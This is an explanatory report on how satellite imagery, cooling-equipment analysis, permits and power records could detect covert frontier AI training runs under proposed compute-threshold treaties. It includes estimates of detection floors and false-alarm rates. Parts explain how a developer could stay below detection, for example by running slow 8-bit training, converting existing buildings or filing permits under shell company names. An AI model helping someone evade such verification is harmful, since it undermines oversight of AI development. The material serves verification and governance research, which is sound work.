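# Detecting covert frontier AI training by watching data-centre construction, and how long this can work

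## What a monitor is looking for

Covert training means training a large AI model while hiding it from a government, treaty partner or regulator that would want to know. During training, specialised chips run side by side for weeks or months, processing text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, which gives the model its abilities. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, which they call floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier training run is one about as large as the largest of its time. In 2024 that meant roughly 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The largest known run since then was about fifty times bigger.

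A monitor first looks for a site big enough to train a frontier model, and then tries to determine what the site is being used for. The chips need buildings, power lines and cooling plant, which at the frontier are large enough for a satellite to photograph during construction, although it can't observe the computation itself.

### Who would hide a run, and who would look for it

A state might train covertly after signing an agreement that caps training, either to get ahead or because it suspects the other side of cheating. A company subject to a domestic licensing rule might do so to avoid having its licence delayed or refused. To hide the work, a state can close its airspace, put the data centre on a military base and keep the electricity records secret. A company has to get building permits and a grid connection from people who have no duty to keep its plans secret, though it can also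 move the work abroad or rent someone else's chips.

A rival state would rely on its national technical means, which are its own satellites and other intelligence, used without the monitored state's permission. An international inspectorate could work like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which, as Wasil and colleagues note, uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. A domestic regulator can demand documents. Outsiders can also monitor construction. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses satellite images and permits to track the building of the largest AI data centres in a public database, launched in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

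Wasil and colleagues distinguish two violations that monitors might have to catch. One is an unauthorised data centre, and the other is an unauthorised training run, which may take place inside a known data centre. Watching construction helps mainly with the first, especially with undeclared sites, which their owners have not reported to the body or state checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that wherever enough computing capacity exists to break an agreement, inspectors must have it under control. If they miss hidden sites, they monitor only the computing that the parties chose to show.

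Wasil and colleagues also want warnings to come before a cheat gains a meaningful advantage. Watching construction helps with this because data centres are slow to build. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that gigawatt-scale sites take about two years. A site can't be used for training until at least part of it has power.

### The politics at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how large a model anyone may train. But at their summit in late September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the dialogue is to cover both risks and benefits, and a separate channel will carry reports of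 AI incidents.

Within days Trump and six American AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored it would break no law. Trump's interest in going further with Beijing looks limited. By 2 October The Star had published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

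People in the industry have pushed for more, and verification is a recurring difficulty. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The last step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and he warns that compliance would be difficult to verify (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He considers a pause in development both infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, so that the option exists if leaders later want it. IFP cites a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through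 international coordination.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers regard AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Much of the draft is about verification because the two countries do not trust each other, so each must be able to verify the other's compliance to its own satisfaction. The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

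A limit of this kind, called a compute threshold, is the amount of computing above which a rule applies to a training run or a site. Other proposals set it higher. According to figures collected by Koopmanschap and Barten, the 2025 plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues would begin its ban at 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would require a licence from 10²⁵ and begin their bans at 10²⁷. The strictest and loosest bans thus differ by a factor of a thousand, and this difference matters more to a monitor using satellites than almost anything else in the proposals.

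### Why training leaves a trace

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few firms in the world can make. The chips draw power around the clock, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that must be removed from the building to protect the equipment. Epoch AI's researchers find that large data centres are discoverable mainly because chillers and cooling towers of the necessary size are hard to hide. Wasil and colleagues add that infrared imaging could detect the heat of a site hidden from ordinary cameras. Builders, electricians, technicians and neighbours might also reveal what they know about a site.

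Power is the most convenient measure of a site's size. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, while facility power also includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so confusing the two adds an error of about 30% to any other uncertainty. Both are measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, enough for around a million American homes.

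### From FLOP to megawatts

A treaty would state its limit in FLOP, while a satellite analyst sees cooling equipment and infers megawatts. The link between them is the chip. Since many types are in use, analysts count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. (FLOP is an amount and FLOP per second a speed; the abbreviations look alike and the literature sometimes blurs them.)

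No chip runs at its peak for long, because it waits for data and for the other chips. Take 40% of peak as the utilisation actually achieved, and let the run last 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. One H100-equivalent then delivers:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a training run by this number gives how many chips it needs. Assuming 1 kilowatt (kW) of IT power for each H100-equivalent, every 1,000 chips need 1 megawatt.

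| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 100 days | IT power | Facility power | Proposed ban on anything larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | 0.4 MW | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | 4 MW | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 38 MW | none of the four |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | 380 MW | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |

The assumption of 1 kW per H100-equivalent is fairly accurate for recent equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW each. The same calculation for two years earlier gives nearly 2 kW, so an older fleet needs more power for the same work and is easier to spot.

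The assumption about training time is less firm. A developer in no hurry can use fewer chips for longer, and stretching the run from 100 to 270 days cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.7. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the practical limit near nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

The number format also matters, because the H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A worked example in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that frontier training now usually uses 8-bit numbers. In that example, 200,000 H100s drawing 300 MW deliver 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. The table would give about 10²⁷ for the same 300 MW. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the example assumes twice the speed per chip but also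 more power, at 1.5 kW per chip.

A developer trying to stay small would use both 8-bit arithmetic and a nine-month run, which together cut the table's figures by a factor of 5.4. A 10²⁷ run would then need about 54,000 H100-equivalents (54 MW of IT power), and a 10²⁶ run about 5,400 (5 MW). The table is best read as showing what a developer on a normal schedule would need.

### Which limits concern visible buildings

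The detection floor is the smallest site that a given method finds reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the floor for satellite images is near 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size delivers 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

Breaking a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP therefore requires a large, visible building. Even a developer who trains slowly with 8-bit arithmetic needs a site five times the detection floor. A 10²⁶ run is visible on a normal schedule but can fall below the floor on a slow one. At 10²⁵ a violator needs about 3 MW, and at 10²⁴ about a third of a megawatt, which plenty of ordinary commercial buildings use. Satellites alone will not enforce a ban at either of these lower levels, and Scher and colleagues do not expect them to. Their draft relies on tracing chips through the supply chain, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, inspections at short notice and whistleblowers.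 Koopmanschap and Barten list the draft's hardware monitoring as starting at 16 H100s, which fit in two servers.

Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and better methods keep raising what a given amount of computing can produce. But the low limit also covers training runs that are harder to see. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimates they cite. Both would have been illegal under the draft, and on the table's assumptions, training either would need less than 1.5 MW.

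Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also propose limits on a site's computing speed. These are easier to convert into building size because the conversion doesn't depend on the length of the run or the utilisation. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and Aguirre anything above 10²⁰. These caps equal 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 and 100 MW. The lower cap is at the detection floor. It is also far stricter than the accompanying ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, since a site running at the cap would need about eight years to complete a run of that size. Licensing would begin at a hundredth of these speeds, around 0.1 and 1 MW, where satellites are again of little use.

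### How large the biggest runs are now

Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the comparison with current models relies on estimates. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which runs to mid-2025, lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating that run today would take about 6,000 H100-equivalents drawing 6 MW for 100 days, so a site below the satellite detection floor could do it. xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would need about 130 MW over the same period.

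Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that is probably out of date. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, including "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic. The estimate is informal and based on hardware and prices, and Anthropic has not disclosed a figure. If the estimate is right, the largest runs have just crossed the highest compute threshold in the proposed bans. A run of that size would use about 380,000 H100-equivalents and 380 MW for 100 days.

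A single training run uses only part of a leading company's computing capacity. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's count, and could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in under three weeks if it did nothing else. OpenAI could have completed a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days with about a twelfth of the computing capacity it had at the end of 2025. A monitor who watches only construction therefore has a good chance of catching a newcomer that must build before it can train, but will miss an established company that reassigns chips it already has.

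## Finding undeclared sites

Nobody can study sharp satellite images of a whole country every week, so analysts narrow the search in steps. They choose areas where a data centre is likely, look there for newly cleared land, work out what kind of building is going up, and compare it with permits and other records. Free, coarse images are good enough for the wide search, so analysts save the expensive, sharp ones for places that look promising.

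Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the lowest price, imaging a country the size of China once would cost more than $140 million. A government with its own satellites doesn't have to buy images, but it still has far too few analysts to examine that much ground.

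### Choosing where to look

Most searches begin with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as its usual starting points. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched the county in Google Earth and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

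Searching near known sites also turns up unknown ones, because data centres cluster where land, power and network connections are available. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, the same researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Finding data centres without a tip is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to the task, since even very large data centres can look too generic to recognise. This weakens treaty monitoring, because a state that is training covertly won't announce its sites. A monitor would then have to start from things the state can't do without, such as high-voltage lines, new power plants, and suppliers of the many specialised components data centres need besides chips. Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that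 suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden sites.

### Spotting cleared land

The standard free source of satellite images is Sentinel-2, a European programme that photographs most of the world's land every few days. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres. A 100,000-square-metre site, about the size of a 100 MW data centre now under construction in the United Arab Emirates, fills 1,000 pixels. A 10 MW building of 2,000 square metres fills only 20, which is enough to notice that a field has become a building site but not to tell what the building is for.

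Analysts compare images of the same place on different dates. They often use a vegetation index, which relies on healthy plants reflecting far more near-infrared light than red light. When bulldozers strip a field, the index falls and stays low. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, corrected for the seasons and found a clear break in the index from construction at 19 sites between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen sites had lost substantial vegetation, and the loss stayed within their footprints.

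But Janosov already knew where the data centres were. Building a housing estate or warehouse strips the ground in the same way, so a monitor who searched for stripped ground to find unknown data centres would find many building sites, few of them data centres. The method also works less well in deserts, which have little vegetation to lose, so analysts there have to rely on changes in the colour and texture of the ground.

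The work is cheap enough for volunteers. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an American advocacy group, held a webinar on monitoring data centres with satellite images, citing their low cost and frequent updates. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, has also funded software to automatically detect and follow large human activities around the world in Sentinel-2 and sharper commercial images.

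Cloud can block ordinary photographs for weeks in rainy regions. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night because they send out microwaves and record the echo. Metal and sharp corners return a strong echo, so a steel frame should show up brightly on ground that used to be flat. But radar images are harder to interpret than photographs, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves their value for tracking data centres to future research.

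### From bare ground to running chips

Construction follows a fairly regular order. Builders clear the site, lay out the halls, pour foundations, put up the steel frame, and add the roof and walls. They then install cooling and electrical equipment. During commissioning, the last stage, engineers test the building and bring it into service. An analyst with several dated images can therefore estimate how far along a project is and check its owner's claims.

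The Federation of American Scientists did this for a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The 100 MW total is enough to power roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Date of image | What the image shows | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units | Nothing yet |
| 14 October 2024 | The outline of the site and a strip of disturbed ground | 15 October: work has begun, with opening by the third quarter of 2025 |
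| 3 April 2025 | Incomplete foundations, with bare earth at the eastern end | 21 April: steel structures complete, first phase due in December 2026 |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer | |
| 22 August 2025 | A metal frame nearing completion, with the eastern end still open | |
| 13 November 2025 | A roof well under way | |

Khazna was right in October 2024 that work had begun, but the opening date it gave was unrealistic, since builders were still working on the roof in November 2025. On the ordinary meaning of "steel structures", its April 2025 claim that they were finished was at least four months early, because images show that the frame was still unfinished in August. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something narrower.

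The case shows that outsiders can check a builder's account with free or cheap images. It is a weaker test of whether they can find an undeclared site, because the analyst searched the archived images after Khazna had announced where it was building and what. Nothing in the May 2024 image, taken before the announcement, marks the place as a future data centre.

A monitor's warning time depends on how long data centres take to build. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that most take 18 to 30 months "from concept to commissioning", which includes planning that satellites cannot photograph. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked when it launched its hub, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 year, which was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, to 3.6 years.

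At Ajman, about 26 months separate the first disturbed ground from the planned end of the first phase. A monitor can't use all of that time, because the early signs of construction are ambiguous. The most reliable signs of a data centre are its cooling and electrical equipment, which builders install after the roof and walls. In November 2025 they were still working on the roof, so an analyst without an announcement might have become confident that this was a data centre only in 2026, with less than 13 months left.

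The warning can be even shorter if a developer opens a site in stages or converts an existing building. Developers often open sites in stages, so the first chips can start running long before construction finishes. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site in New York State where three buildings appeared complete and had cooling equipment, a fourth was an unfinished shell with 17 cooling units already on its roof, and a fifth was only an outline of foundations. Converting an existing building removes the clearing and framing stages. xAI put its first Colossus data centre in a disused factory in Memphis and, by its own account, had it running in about four months.

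Construction delays give the monitor more time to find a site before it starts operating. At a data centre in Vineland, one 50 MW building had a reported start date of October 2025. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, published by SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of construction, describes drone images from March 2026 in which the building's rooftop cooling was fully installed but the building was not yet operating.

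### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

From directly above, a data hall and a distribution warehouse are both wide buildings with flat, pale roofs. The difference is at the edges. A warehouse has loading bays and lorries around it, while a data centre has rows of machinery. Epoch AI looks for three kinds of equipment together:

- **Cooling equipment** stands beside the building or on its roof. Cooling towers are large blocks topped with a few wide fans, which release heat by evaporating water. Air-cooled chillers are longer boxes with many small fans.
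- **Backup generators** are plain rectangular units, usually diesel, in a regular row along the building. They have no fans on top, which distinguishes them from chillers.
- **A substation**, where power from the grid arrives and transformers lower its voltage, looks from above like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

None of these signs is conclusive alone, since factories have substations, hospitals have generators and shopping centres have chillers. But a single windowless hall with large numbers of all three is unusual.

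Identifying a data centre's features, such as its cooling fans, takes commercial satellite images with pixels smaller than a metre. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of 50 centimetres or better for most features, and better than 30 centimetres for the small fans on air-cooled chillers. The cooling-tower fans at Google's data centre in Omaha are 5.5 metres across, so each spans about 18 pixels in a 30-centimetre image but only half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. If analysts can see the fans clearly enough to count them, they can also use them to estimate the site's power.

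Data-centre designs vary between countries and companies, so an analyst trained on American sites can make mistakes elsewhere. Substations in China and the Gulf are often inside plain buildings. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Amazon's standard design is common but has no obvious cooling fans outside, which are the most useful identifying feature, though not because anyone tried to hide them. One such building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

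Correctly identifying a building as a data centre does not show what it is used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Thermal images can help show whether a building is in use, because chips running and being cooled around the clock may keep it within a narrow temperature range. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that takes images day and night with 3.5-metre pixels. DataCentreNews UK reports that a planned constellation could revisit a site up to 20 times a day.

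### How small a site satellites can find

The best public evidence on this comes from Data Center Classifier, a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to distinguish data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

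That is the basis for the 10 MW detection floor, and it is weak evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites were in the sample or how often the classifier raised false alarms. A perfect score on a small sample proves little. If there were 20 larger sites, for example, a classifier that misses one in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

The floor could also be lower than 10 MW. The largest site the classifier missed had 3.2 MW, and the sample had no sites between that and 10 MW, so the classifier's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. A slow 10²⁶ FLOP run in 8-bit arithmetic needs about 5 MW, which falls in this untested range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their number is based on a single open study, and that more effort or secret methods might find smaller sites.

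They support the number by arguing that smaller sites use different kinds of cooling equipment. The table gives their reasoning for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The training-run sizes assume 100 days at 40% utilisation, as before.

| H100-equivalents | IT power | Largest run in 100 days | Cooling equipment outside | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Large cooling plant, about ten times that of the next size down | Yes |
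| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | No |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a lot of cooling equipment for its size. The chips and their supporting equipment fit into about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall towers on the ground next to a small hall is therefore unusual. Towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

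Below that, builders switch to air-cooled chillers, and the cooling equipment no longer looks unusual. Central chillers serve 19% of American commercial floor space, including supermarkets and mid-size offices. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning found on 43% of commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they still record only the outside.

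The argument gives good reason to think that a 1 MW site is nearly impossible to recognise from above. It is less convincing in claiming that a 10 MW site will always stand out, because developers don't have to use cooling towers. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest in the world, uses air-cooled chillers. At that scale there are so many chillers that they are conspicuous. A 10 MW site would have a tenth as many as a 100 MW site, and an analyst might not notice them at first.

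### False alarms

A monitor has to recognise data centres in images without flagging other buildings. Specificity is the share of buildings that are not data centres that a classifier correctly rejects. A classifier with 99% specificity wrongly flags, on average, one in every 100 such buildings.

Take a hypothetical country with a million large buildings, 20 of which are undeclared AI data centres. Suppose the classifier finds all 20 and has a specificity of 99%:

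1,000,000 buildings × 1% ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 500 is real. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to 1,000 and make one alarm in 51 real. The search would also correctly identify data centres that have nothing to do with AI. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

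Analysts could manage 10,000 alarms from their desks. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one analyst's work. Buying a new high-resolution image of every candidate site, at $1,000 each, would cost $10 million. But inspectors could never visit 10,000 buildings, and no government would let them try, so analysts would have to narrow the list to a few dozen before anyone asks for access.

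The most effective way to reduce false alarms is to look only at what has changed. If 2% of the million buildings were built or enlarged in the past year, the same classifier would raise 200 false alarms. This is the main advantage of watching construction over searching finished buildings. But watching construction misses data centres that already existed when monitoring started, and those inside converted factories.

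False positives have also been a problem in mapping other infrastructure from satellite images. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a worldwide map of solar farms and wind turbines, needed a separate model to filter them out, and its makers warn that such filtering takes considerable labour. Solar farms and turbines are probably easier to recognise than data centres, since they stand in the open and look much alike everywhere. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated searching for data centres as still mostly an idea.

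### Checking candidates against records

Records help to rule out unrelated buildings, and often reveal a site before construction starts. In the United States, the most useful records are air-quality permits, because almost every data centre has emergency diesel generators and the owner normally needs permission to run them. The application may give the number of generators, the planned buildings, the address and the owner.

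Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how three people at an energy-data company spent most of a summer going through such permits, as well as investor presentations, company websites and local news. Developers had often tried to stay anonymous by using false names on permits, which conceal a project's owner but not the project itself. Meta used a company called Wildcat LLC, and OpenAI's Stargate project in Texas appeared in the state's files as Longhorn Data Center, with 312 pages of detail.

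*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post that adapts methods used against money laundering, proposes linking building permits, grid connection requests, electricity use, job advertisements, water consumption and satellite data in one system. Public tenders are worth adding where the state is the builder, because inviting bids for transformers or chillers leaves a record even if nobody announces the data centre. A site that uses public power also can't easily avoid requesting a grid connection, because the grid operator has to plan for the load. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024, many of them large data centres.

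Electricity records can also reveal a site that is already running. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night, while a data centre's consumption stays high and nearly flat. The supplying utility can see a steady load of 10 MW. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. At 1 MW, the sites with similar patterns include hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of them.

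Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent checks, so that each removes mistakes the other leaves. If the second check cleared 99% of the 10,000 false alarms, only 100 would remain beside the 20 real sites. That rate is probably too optimistic. Refrigeration gives a warehouse both large cooling equipment and a flat electricity demand, so a building that the first check wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by the second.

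Records also contain errors, mostly entries for projects that don't exist. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* describes permits for sites where construction never starts and schedules that slip by years. SynMax has a commercial interest in saying this, because it sells a product that tracks 886 campuses with weekly satellite images, but independent evidence supports the claim. Fermi America states on its website that its Project Matador is under construction, while satellite images reviewed for Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* show no noticeable activity for months.

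Addresses can also be misleading. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took addresses from commercial records, matched each one to a building outline and then inspected aerial images by hand. The paper cautions that an address may belong to another building on the same campus, and that new sites may not appear in the available images.

Records are also much less useful for finding sites in another country. American researchers can read many US permits online, but a government searching for sites in a rival state has only the records that state publishes or that its own spies obtain.

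### How much the public search has found

Epoch AI's database is the best available test of what outsiders can achieve by combining all these methods. In August 2026 it covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia, according to *AI Data Centers*. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the sites in the database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15% in November 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, partly because nobody knows the world total exactly.

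The missing half is not evidence of concealment, because Epoch AI is a small institute that prioritises the largest sites, concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Even so, it tripled the share it covers in a year, which shows that many large sites could be found by looking. A government with more analysts and its own satellites should do considerably better.

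Epoch AI also warns that its search can miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. 100 MW is ten times the detection floor that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Clymer's classifier. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Clymer's program only had to recognise data centres in a sample someone had already assembled, while Epoch AI's researchers have to find the sites first. Without tips or permit records, the smallest site a monitor can reliably find may be closer to 100 MW than to 10 MW, and a 100 MW site can complete a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

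## Judging a site's size and use

A data centre's cooling equipment is usually the best outside evidence of its size, because a site can't use more power for long than its cooling can remove as heat. Epoch AI estimates IT power from images of that equipment and converts it into H100-equivalents. The result is a fair guide to what a site could train, but it is much harder to judge from outside whether the owner is training anything there.

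### From fans to H100-equivalents

The analyst starts by identifying the type of cooling, because the types differ widely in how much heat they remove. Each cooling-tower fan at Google's data centre in Omaha removes about 15 MW of heat, while a whole air-cooled chiller at xAI's Colossus 2 removes less than 2 MW. Confusing two types can ruin the estimate. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They realised this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error.

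Next, the analyst counts the cooling units and their fans, and measures either the width of the fans or the floor area of each unit. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, misjudging the width of a 5.5-metre fan by one pixel changes its calculated area by about 11%. Epoch AI has fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and these models estimate how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove.

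One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. The two figures agree to within 1%, but both are nominal ratings, so they don't show how much heat the towers remove on a given day.

How much heat a cooling unit can remove depends partly on how the owner runs it. A fan moves more air when it spins faster, and a photograph doesn't show its speed. The temperatures of the air and water also matter. According to Epoch AI, the specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. An estimate of 200 MW could therefore correspond to a real capacity of 100 to 400 MW.

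Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had other evidence, such as a known number of chips, its cooling estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because Epoch AI used some of the same reference values to tune the model, and the values come from sites with some published information. Errors could be larger for an undeclared site with unfamiliar equipment.

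Power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so the analyst divides by a small allowance for them, which Epoch AI calls the cooling overhead:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Peak facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for other owners. Both power estimates describe what the site could use, which may be more than it uses now, because a new hall may have all its cooling in place but only half its chips.

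The last step is to convert power into computing capacity, and the analyst has to know or guess the type of chip to do this. Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened. It divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100.

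Misidentifying a site's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than miscounting its cooling fans. Epoch AI's figures for the Memphis sites imply about 1.39 kW per H100-equivalent when the chips are H100s, but 0.86 kW when they are Nvidia's newer GB200s. A 100 MW site could therefore have 72,000 H100-equivalents or 116,000. The gap can grow further as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will rise by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 MW, by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity more than quadruples.

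At an undeclared site, the analyst may not know who owns it, let alone which chips the owner has bought. The chips could be smuggled or made by Huawei, whose chips need more power for the same work. The analyst's estimate of the site's power in megawatts would still hold, but they could give little more than a range for its computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

Other evidence can narrow the range of estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power, some from direct reports and others from its own models of the cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Backup generators are another check because owners often install enough to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centres.

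### Colossus, a site with published figures

xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis is a good test because the local utility, environmental groups and xAI itself have all released information about it. It is also an awkward site to measure, since for a time it used both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates of Colossus's capacity ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. If these figures are for facility power, they correspond to about 115,000 to 290,000 H100-equivalents with the site's current mix of chips. In 100 days, a site at the bottom of that range could complete a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one at the top could just reach 10²⁷, the limit in the loosest of the proposed bans. A monitor with only the cooling estimate couldn't tell whether Colossus could break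 that ban in a run of normal length.

The match with 300 MW is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 300 MW is the power xAI requested from the grid and excludes what the company generates itself. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now puts IT power alone at 340 MW, for about 230,000 chips. Facility power would then be between 410 and 480 MW, which is still within the original range, but only because the range is so wide.

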